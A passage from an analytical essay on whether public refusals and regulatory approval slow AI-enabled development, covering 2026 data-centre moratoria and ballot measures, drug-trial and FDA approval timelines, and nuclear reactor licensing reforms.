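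A lack of resources can slow even fields that need no permission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could slow AI research, even though better algorithms rarely need a licence. These include human labour (if AI can do only some parts of the research), data, and computing power for training and experiments. Whoever allocates the computers could therefore hold the field back without legal power to forbid research.

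### Measurements that would settle the values

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Higher scores on AI tests would therefore settle little of the disagreement.

Researchers could learn more about ρ from spending. When AI makes a task ten times cheaper, spending on it relative to everything else falls to about a fifth of its old level if σ is 0.3, but only to about three quarters if σ is 0.87, the top of Erdil and Besiroglu's range. Company accounts could show which value is closer for chip design or legal drafting. Researchers would have to leave out any new tasks that firms gave to AI once it was cheap, because these would make substitution look easier than it is.

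To estimate f for a single project, someone would have to record the days when all work stopped to wait for a decision. The official length of a permit review isn't enough, since developers often do other work during the review.

We can more easily observe whether resources can move. If a licensing office receives twice as many applications and within a year or two decides twice as many, to the same standard, money and staff are reaching the slow step. If the number of decisions stays the same and the backlog grows, money and staff aren't reaching it. Counting approvals alone would be misleading, because an office can approve more applications by checking each one less carefully.

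Measuring the quality of proposals requires comparing AI-designed drugs with other drugs for the same disease, in the same kind of trial. Early results will be unreliable, because failures and successes may take different lengths of time to show up, and companies tend to announce successes first.

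## Whether refusals hold when the stakes are high: data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, test whether people can keep saying no when a great deal of money depends on their consent. JPMorgan estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach about $750 billion this year (quoted in David Goldman, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, CNN, 2026). Yet a town council can turn one of these projects down. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right that large gains wear down regulation, such refusals should not last long.

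### The approvals a data centre needs

No single authority approves a data centre in the United States. A developer usually needs the approvals below and can apply for several at once, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the individual times.

| Approval | Who gives it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or a special land-use permit | City, township or county | A few months to more than a year |
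| Air permit for generators or a power plant | State environmental agency, sometimes a county | Weeks for standard equipment, a year or more for a large plant |
| Stormwater and other water permits | Mostly the state agency; the Army Corps of Engineers for many wetlands | Days for a routine construction permit, many months for wetlands |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under state or federal rules | One year to several years |

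A data centre built on land already zoned for industry may not need a vote. Nearly every data centre has backup generators that need an air permit, but one that runs its own gas plant needs a much bigger permit. For major sources of pollution, the federal Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide once an application is complete.

The grid connection tends to take longest. Engineers have to check whether existing lines can carry the load, and the utility may have to build new ones. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that its largest new connections could take up to seven years. Building the data centre itself typically takes 18 to 24 months.

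### From single refusals to statewide pauses

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer redesigned the project to use far less water and pursued the same site under county rules. In 2026 states also began to refuse data centres.

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order that pauses, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. Meanwhile the state's Department of Public Service is studying how data centres affect energy demand, water, air and noise, according to *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*, a notice from ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies. CBS News' *New York enacts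 nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the pause will end once officials have finished new standards.

The order exempts applications that the state had already declared complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), and WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals, research centres and schools. The order will probably delay a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County. The legislature has also passed a moratorium with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, which Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto.

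Texas has had two pauses, one on grid connections and one on environmental permits. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's main grid. The same day ERCOT, the grid's operator, halted its study of new connections and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The permit pause ended on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, so some of the checking would have happened anyway.

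The US Energy Information Administration responded within days. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for August forecast that Texas electricity demand would grow by 6% in 2027, down from the 14% forecast in July. The difference is roughly 4 or 5 gigawatts of continuous demand, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. The agency published the new forecast on 11 August, so it reflects the pause itself and not anything the auditors found.

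It may also overstate the loss. Most data centres that will draw power in 2027 must already be under construction, and the pause exempted those that already had approval to connect, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). State regulators plan to discuss the audit on 17 December. If connections resumed soon afterwards, much of the missing growth could still arrive in 2027. But Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and promised during the campaign to keep data centres paused until legislators pass stricter laws.

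Local governments have acted even more often. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI computing, counts more than 300 local moratoria. The National League of Cities lists only 76 local governments that have restricted data centres or tried to, but its tracker isn't exhaustive. Three of those 76 have permanent bans, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026), and most of the others chose temporary pauses, such as the 150-day pause in Charlotte, North Carolina. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

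On 3 November, voters in ten states favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections, counts 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 as wins for tighter limits.

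Many of these measures are milder than a ban. Some apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days. Others are strict. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

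Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group's name suggests it isn't neutral, but even if the true ratio was much lower, the companies gained very little from outspending their opponents. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, so the votes probably took place where opponents were unusually well organised. But opposition is also common elsewhere. CNN's Goldman cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed AI data centres.

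### Counting what refusals have stopped

No organisation publishes a single reliable count of data centre projects blocked, delayed and completed, and the partial counts seem to contradict one another. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, reported that protesters "blocked or delayed" at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. That was its highest quarterly total since it began counting in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). The total includes projects that were only delayed, although the article's headline describes them all as blocked.

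SemiAnalysis reached a far smaller number by counting only the projects that moratoria were likely to delay. Its analysts, with the help of AI agents, compared each moratorium with the records of thousands of projects. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria, but they judged only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, likely to open late as a result. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of American data centre capacity in 2027, more than double the figure for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Builders are already putting up the structures for 22 of those gigawatts.

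Moratoria usually block new applications without cancelling old approvals. Many also end before the developer would have needed the permit, or don't cover the site. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they affect almost none of the capacity that companies plan to build there. In Texas, Brownsville removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply to it. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project by adopting a moratorium before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed for its permit. Local approval has slipped to 2027, but NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

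The two counts differ partly because Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents held up without a moratorium, for example by persuading a council to vote against a single site. SemiAnalysis counts only moratoria, and it left out the Texas permit pause. Blocked applications are also a poor measure of lost data centres, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. By August ERCOT had received requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. In September it excluded 373 of these projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first round of connection studies.

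The national figures are also inflated. Companies have announced 3,969 new American data centres, of which 802 are under construction, according to the research company Aterio. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 gigawatts they are planning, and to take a decade to do it. Refusing projects among the 385 gigawatts he expects to go unbuilt would not reduce how much the industry builds.

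The research firm Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due in 2025 ran late, whatever the reason, so as many as 80 may have opened on time. In February 2026 its database contained only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Forecasters disagree about how much of the planned AI capacity will open on time. Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the capacity due between now and 2028 to do so, compared with a historical rate of 72%. SemiAnalysis has dismissed similar claims about 2026 as based on bad data. Its own forecast of how much the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis is probably the better guide to the next year, because its analysts review every site dozens of times a year.

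None of these counts includes projects that nobody proposed because a ban was already in place. The number of such projects may be growing. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that local and state governments were increasingly acting before any developer had proposed a specific project.

### Power plants on site, and the dispute in Memphis

A developer can avoid a pause on grid connections by not using the grid. The day after Abbott announced his audit, Mondaq's legal note *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without an ERCOT connection. Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that will have no grid connection, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). A developer that relies on a gas plant instead of the grid still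 needs permission from a different body, because the plant requires an air permit.

Elon Musk's company xAI built first and got its permit later. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, which it says took 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air permit. Its defenders said that temporary turbines didn't need one for the first year. Environmental lawyers disagreed and counted as many as 35 turbines on the site in 2025, and the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue. When the county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, the computers had been running for most of a year.

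xAI's gamble succeeded, at least in speed, but it may have hurt other companies. Mother Jones traces much of the current national opposition to data centres back to the Black-led groups in Memphis that fought over the site's pollution and the lack of public oversight.

The second Texas pause could have closed off this route. The law firm Bracewell said it applied to data centres whether or not they were in ERCOT's queue, so it covered sites that made their own power. But it lasted only eight weeks, and the Houston Chronicle found that at least six of the 14 projects it reviewed made progress in that time, some under other permits and some with no active permit, according to the Off the Kuff blog post *The data center pause is officially over*. The operators say they complied with the agency's orders, and some say the agency gave them permission to continue.

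Some construction permits also went through after Abbott's order. The agency suspended them, then switched off its automated electronic filing system and required paper applications that staff would review, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story in La Nación. Automatic approval had removed human review, and officials had to restore it before they could reliably refuse anyone. Soon after the pause ended, SpaceX received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base in south Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

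### Willing places, payments and federal orders

Companies can also build data centres where people are more willing to have them. Tech:NYC, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that New York's pause would send investment elsewhere, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The group has an interest in predicting this, but after visiting Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of The Economist similarly guessed that moratoria affect where companies build more than whether they build.

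Companies can also avoid a refusal by building smaller data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest projects face delays. Such sites fall below New York's threshold, and the smaller ones fit under a 25-megawatt cap. But a company would need forty 25-megawatt sites to match a one-gigawatt campus, and each would need its own land and connection. Small sites may suit running finished models better than training new ones, because training works best when the chips are close together.

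Developers can offer money too. St. Louis, Missouri, secured about $15 million in community benefits in exchange for supporting a project. President Trump has required data centres to pay an "energy dividend" to local communities and has asked technology companies to promise to cover their own power costs. The trade journalist Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that several operators in Texas agreed to Abbott's standards within a week of his order.

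These sums are small for the companies. Van Nieuwerburgh's 180 gigawatts would cost about $10 trillion to build, or $55 billion per gigawatt. Texas asked developers for a security of $50,000 per megawatt to join the first round of connection studies. That is $50 million per gigawatt, about 0.1% of the building cost. Sonal Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports an August warning from the energy research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion, about half a percent of what that capacity would cost to build.

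Companies could therefore afford to pay communities far more than they do now. Whether more money would win consent depends on what people object to. Many voters blame data centres for higher electricity bills, which a company could offset. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, says its analysis "does not yet show a clear relationship" between data centre growth and electricity prices. Residents who object to noise, or who don't want AI at all, would be harder to compensate.

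To speed up permits, Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them, and to offer federal land as sites. The order did not change local zoning or most state permitting, the powers that New York, Texas and the towns used in 2026.

### Shortages that no permit would cure

Builders would still lack power and equipment even if every council and agency approved every project. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one working unit. The agency expects these shortages to last for years and lowered its forecast of data centre electricity use because of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related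 Investment By 2030* (2026). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now supply at their peak.

Even so, the IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, slightly slower than the 17% in 2025. The agency tracked 93 large AI sites and estimated that their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts by September 2026.

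Companies that generate their own power face other shortages, of equipment and labour. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, reports that bookings for its power generators have doubled to $200 billion, and JPMorgan says that waiting times for the transformers that connect power plants have tripled. Transformers, batteries and circuit breakers account for less than a tenth of the cost of a data centre, according to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*, but a data centre cannot open without them. Labour is also scarce, because a large campus can need thousands of electricians and other workers at once.

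Most of these limits are physical or industrial, but the grid is also limited partly by permission. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the IEA's findings, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), transmission projects can take three to five times as long as the solar and wind farms they serve. Much of that time is spent getting landowners and several layers of government to agree to a route. Some of the delay blamed on a lack of grid capacity therefore comes from the need to get permission for power lines, rather than for the data centres themselves.

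Equipment shortages also hide the effect of refusals. Suppose a developer has ordered a turbine that will arrive in three years, and the building takes two years to construct. A one-year moratorium would not delay the project, because the building would still be ready when the turbine arrives. A two-year moratorium would delay it by a year. If manufacturers cut the wait for turbines to two years, even a one-year moratorium would delay the project by a year. The same refusal will delay projects more once equipment is easier to get.

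### Whether building fell, moved or became dearer

Refusals have so far done little to reduce total data-centre capacity. The 2.3 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to be late equal about 6% of the capacity it forecasts for 2027, and that forecast has barely changed in a year. Texas could change this, because the loss in the EIA's August forecast is about twice the total in the SemiAnalysis count.

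There is better evidence that refusals have changed where and how companies build, though most of it is individual cases such as Tucson and Brownsville. Refusals have also made building somewhat more expensive for newcomers. Owners of approved sites may gain, because new limits protect them from competition and let them charge higher rents.

It is too early to judge the refusals of 2026 by the number of data centres that open. Most of these refusals stop new applications, and a project that applied in 2026 would usually open in 2028 or later. The first sign of a real reduction in building would be a fall in new applications across many states at once. If applications fell in some states and rose in others, companies would only be moving their projects.

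The evidence from data centres gives only moderate support to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Construction has continued, as they would expect, but the companies have seldom overturned a refusal. They spent heavily on the November votes and lost nearly all of them. They kept building because they had a stock of earlier approvals and a supply of places that had not yet refused, and both will shrink if more communities vote as these 40 did.

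Refusals would reduce total data-centre construction if they covered nearly every workable site, or something every site needs, and lasted longer than the wait for power and equipment. A single town can't meet these conditions, and even a national moratorium would leave companies free to build abroad. A state as large as Texas might come close for a few years, particularly if Hinojosa's pause covered both grid connections and air permits, so that developers couldn't use one to get around a pause on the other.

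## Whether approval can be made faster: drug trials and reactor licences

Unlike most towns that vote against data centres, drug and nuclear regulators rarely want to keep a technology out, but companies can spend many years getting their approval. If regulators could decide much faster without checking less, people would keep the power to refuse machine-designed technology without delaying it much. In 2025 and 2026 the United States tried to speed up both drug and nuclear approvals.

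### Ten years from first dose to approval

After laboratory and animal tests, a company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The company then sends the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trade group BIO and two data firms calculated average times and success rates for 2011 to 2020.

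| Stage | Usual number of people | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

A drug that enters Phase I has about an 8% chance of approval, calculated by multiplying the success rates at each stage. Regulators insist on trials because most drugs that look promising enough to test on people turn out to be unfit for sale.

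Drug development has recently become slower, even as AI has sped up design. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. Gaps between trials added about 17 months to a typical programme in 2024 (Roland, *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, 2025) and grew by three months in 2025 (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026).

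If recruiting patients takes 16 months for each of three trials, it accounts for about four of the ten years, or 40%. The regulator's review and the gaps between trials take about three years, or 30%. That leaves about three years for treating patients, monitoring them and analysing the results.

These categories overlap. The last three years include some paperwork, because hospitals have to sign contracts before they can enrol anyone, and the gaps include some useful work, such as studying one trial's results before designing the next. But IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer, who wrote the Applied Clinical Trials article, blames many of the gaps on late decisions and poor preparation inside drug companies. His firm sells help with such problems, so he has an interest in blaming them. If he is right, a faster regulator would remove only part of the paperwork.

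### An AI-designed drug reaches Phase III

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company finished early discovery in 18 months after testing only 78 molecules, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish technology report *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*. Drugs normally take four to five years to become ready for human testing.

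Insilico gave the drug to its first volunteer in November 2021. In a Phase IIa trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is encouraging, but fewer than 20 patients took that dose, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

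The company announced the first Phase III patient on 9 September 2026. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat each for 52 weeks, measuring how fast their lung capacity declines. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if things go well. The drug could therefore reach the market in 2029 or 2030, about ten years after the project began.

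AI probably saved two or three years at the start. It could not save much afterwards, because it cannot shorten a one-year treatment. But that year is only a quarter to a third of the time Xu expects, and the rest goes on finding patients, analysing results and getting approval. Almost two years also passed between Insilico's first Phase IIa results, in late 2024, and its first dose to a Phase III patient, which was longer than it took to find the target and design the molecule.

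Other AI-designed drugs have done well in early trials. Small companies that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above comparable companies, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Their Phase II success rate was no higher than their peers'. The sample is small, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. AI may have become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at choosing biological targets, since most of these companies designed drugs for targets that scientists already knew.

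### Better drugs do not always mean faster trials

Amodei suggested in a 2026 interview with Patel that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries predict human responses to osteoporosis drugs unusually well, so almost 84% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed. Yet only two drugs are now in late-stage development. To see whether a drug prevents fractures, companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

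Bone density changes much sooner than the fracture rate, and a regulator can accept it as a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept bone density this way. The science was ready, she says, but each company held its own trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and opaque.

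Surrogate endpoints also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts short-term measures for blood cancers, but does so about half the time for solid tumours. A regulator that requires the slower measure can therefore delay a treatment by discouraging companies from starting work on it.

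Better success rates can still speed up drug development indirectly. A company could prepare for Phase III while Phase II is running, but at a 29% Phase II success rate it would pay for about three and a half preparations for every one it used. At 60% it would pay for fewer than two. If AI improves Phase II results, companies will have more reason to prepare early and close the gaps between trials.

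### What the FDA changed

The fastest reviews came from the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA launched in June 2025. For drugs that served national priorities, the agency promised decisions in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The first four approvals came within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. These were relatively easy cases, including a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, a combination of two existing cancer drugs, and a slow-release antibiotic that the agency first approved in 2002.

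Even a successful voucher saves only about nine or ten months out of ten years, and the programme had other drawbacks. Critics complained that the FDA's political leaders chose the drugs and made the decisions in secret. In June 2026 an internal FDA memo confirmed that Tracy Beth Høeg, while acting head of the agency's drug centre, had interfered in the review of the diabetes drug Tzield, according to BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*. Sanofi, which makes Tzield, had reportedly asked to give up the drug's voucher.

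By November the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. But Reuters reported that the agency had awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA says work on the programme continues. Nine drugs still in the programme may return to ordinary review times, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

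In 2025 the government also cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, close to a fifth of the workforce. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but they rely on colleagues who schedule meetings, maintain databases and inspect factories. It is too early to know whether the fast reviews let through unsafe drugs, because the first reviews are only about a year old and rare side effects can take longer to appear.

A 1992 reform gives better evidence. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in exchange for review deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. The extra staff shortened the wait, but the deadlines may have pushed some reviewers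 to decide before they were ready.

In February 2026 the FDA also reduced its default requirement for approval from two pivotal trials to one. This changed less than it seemed to, since 66% of the new drugs that its drug centre approved in 2024 already relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Companies often run two Phase III trials at the same time, so dropping one may save more money than time. FDA leaders estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

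By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance in two independent trials. The FDA still requires supporting evidence alongside a single trial, and its leaders argue that one excellent trial is better than two poor ones. Deva Puranam, a life sciences adviser, warns in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that regulators will mistake flukes for breakthroughs.

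The FDA has been slower to show results from AI. In June 2025 it gave staff an assistant called Elsa, which summarises documents and helps with reviews. The following month, CNN reported that employees had found made-up studies in its output. Models have improved considerably since then, but a reviewer who has to check every summary against the original saves little time.

A more promising experiment could shorten the gaps between trial phases. In April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials that send it results as they come in, according to Akin's *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026). If officials have already seen most of the data when a phase ends, they and the company can agree on the next phase sooner.

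### Starting first trials sooner

A Phase I trial can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). The agency has 30 days to object to an application for a first human trial, so its formal review accounts for little of the difference. The FDA concedes that unclear requirements lead companies to prepare far more data than they need.

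Australia has removed a duplicate permission for most early drug trials. A hospital ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews the trial, and the company then only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop it. Teslo reports that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones. Her figure is only a rough guide because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders, but it fits Insilico's decision to dose its first rentosertib volunteer in Australia.

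In June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, which aims to shorten early drug development by up to a year. Under an FDA pilot, research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and companies can submit them in parts. The agency formally announced the pilot on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In November the acting commissioner described strong interest in it (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*), but this isn't yet evidence that trials start sooner.

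The pilot may not address the main delay. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, two former FDA officials blame slow hospitals and ethics boards more than the agency. Each hospital's board may demand its own changes to the same trial. Dave Penake, who heads the drug company Saol Therapeutics, thinks a single central board could save 6 to 12 months. In 2022 the FDA proposed requiring one for most multi-site trials, and TrialBlazer may revive the idea. But the lawyer Heidi Gertner expects resistance, because hospitals don't like to give up oversight of research on their own premises.

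### What Operation Warp Speed could not shorten

COVID vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of human trials to emergency authorisation, while vaccines approved in the previous five years had taken a median of more than nine years. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. It gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so design took only days of a process that lasted about eleven months.

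Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, saved time mainly by paying companies to carry out steps in parallel. It spent billions of dollars on factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases, and FDA staff read data as it arrived. The government also shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits, which left people with vaccine injuries to seek compensation from a limited public fund.

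Moderna's COVID vaccine trial still involved some waits. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and researchers had to wait until enough of the 30,000 participants caught COVID to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The virus was spreading rapidly, so this wait was unusually short. The FDA also insisted on about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the participants, although the White House initially resisted the rule. Officials could have chosen a shorter period, but they would have had less chance of spotting side effects before millions of healthy people took the vaccine.

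### How reactor licensing came to take years

The Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs, partly because critics did not trust one agency to do both, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A court had already ruled in 1971 that each plant needed a full environmental review. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC paused licensing and ordered expensive changes to plants under construction.

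Companies also needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so opponents could block a plant after its owners had paid for it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never sold power commercially, because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The NRC later created a combined licence to reduce this risk.

Even the new licence took the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia about four years to get. They applied for permission to build two more reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor then took more than eleven years to build and began commercial operation in July 2023. An 18-month licensing decision would have saved about two and a half of those fifteen years.

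Unfamiliar designs can take even longer to approve. NuScale, which designs small reactors, filed an application of about 12,000 pages at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not finish certifying the design until January 2023. The agency approved a more powerful version in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application for it. The second review was easier because NRC staff already understood most of the design.

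### New deadlines and four test reactors

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, reduced the hourly fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors. It directed the agency to regulate efficiently as well as safely, made it easier to hire specialists, and set a 25-month target for reviewing applications for some new reactors at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025 an executive order from President Trump gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company could build and run a new reactor.

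That deadline has had little time to produce results, because decisions on applications accepted after the order are not due until late November 2026 at the earliest. An earlier application suggests that the agency can work at this pace. NRC staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, rather than the 27 months originally scheduled. But TerraPower had applied only for a construction permit and needs a separate licence to run the plant.

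Another of the May 2025 orders set a goal of bringing at least three advanced test reactors to *criticality* by 4 July 2026. A reactor is critical when its fission chain reaction sustains itself. The Department of Energy authorised these tests itself, so the companies did not need an NRC licence (New Atlas, *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical*).

| Reactor | Company | Reached criticality in 2026 |
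|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July |

Aalo's reactor became critical at 12:20 a.m. on the day of the deadline, eight months after the company broke ground, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*. The Department of Energy (2026) had declared the goal met a few days earlier, when Unity became the third reactor to reach criticality. Only three of the 11 projects the department picked for its main pilot programme in August 2025 met the deadline. Unity came through a separate programme.

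Approval can be quick when it runs alongside construction, as it did for Valar's reactor. The department gave preliminary approval to the company's safety analysis in February 2026 and final approval on 23 April, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. The reactor went critical eight weeks later, on a site that had been empty nine months before.

These were "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. They check the physics of the core but not whether a plant can run safely at full power for decades. Valar has since begun raising its reactor's power. Aalo hopes to supply data centres, but it needs NRC permission to sell the commercial version of its reactor.

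### Whether speed cost independence

Critics of the reactor programme object more to who approved the tests than to the results. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and was trying to meet a presidential deadline, so it had the same conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the test reactors without public consultation, cutting hundreds of pages and sharing the new versions with the companies.

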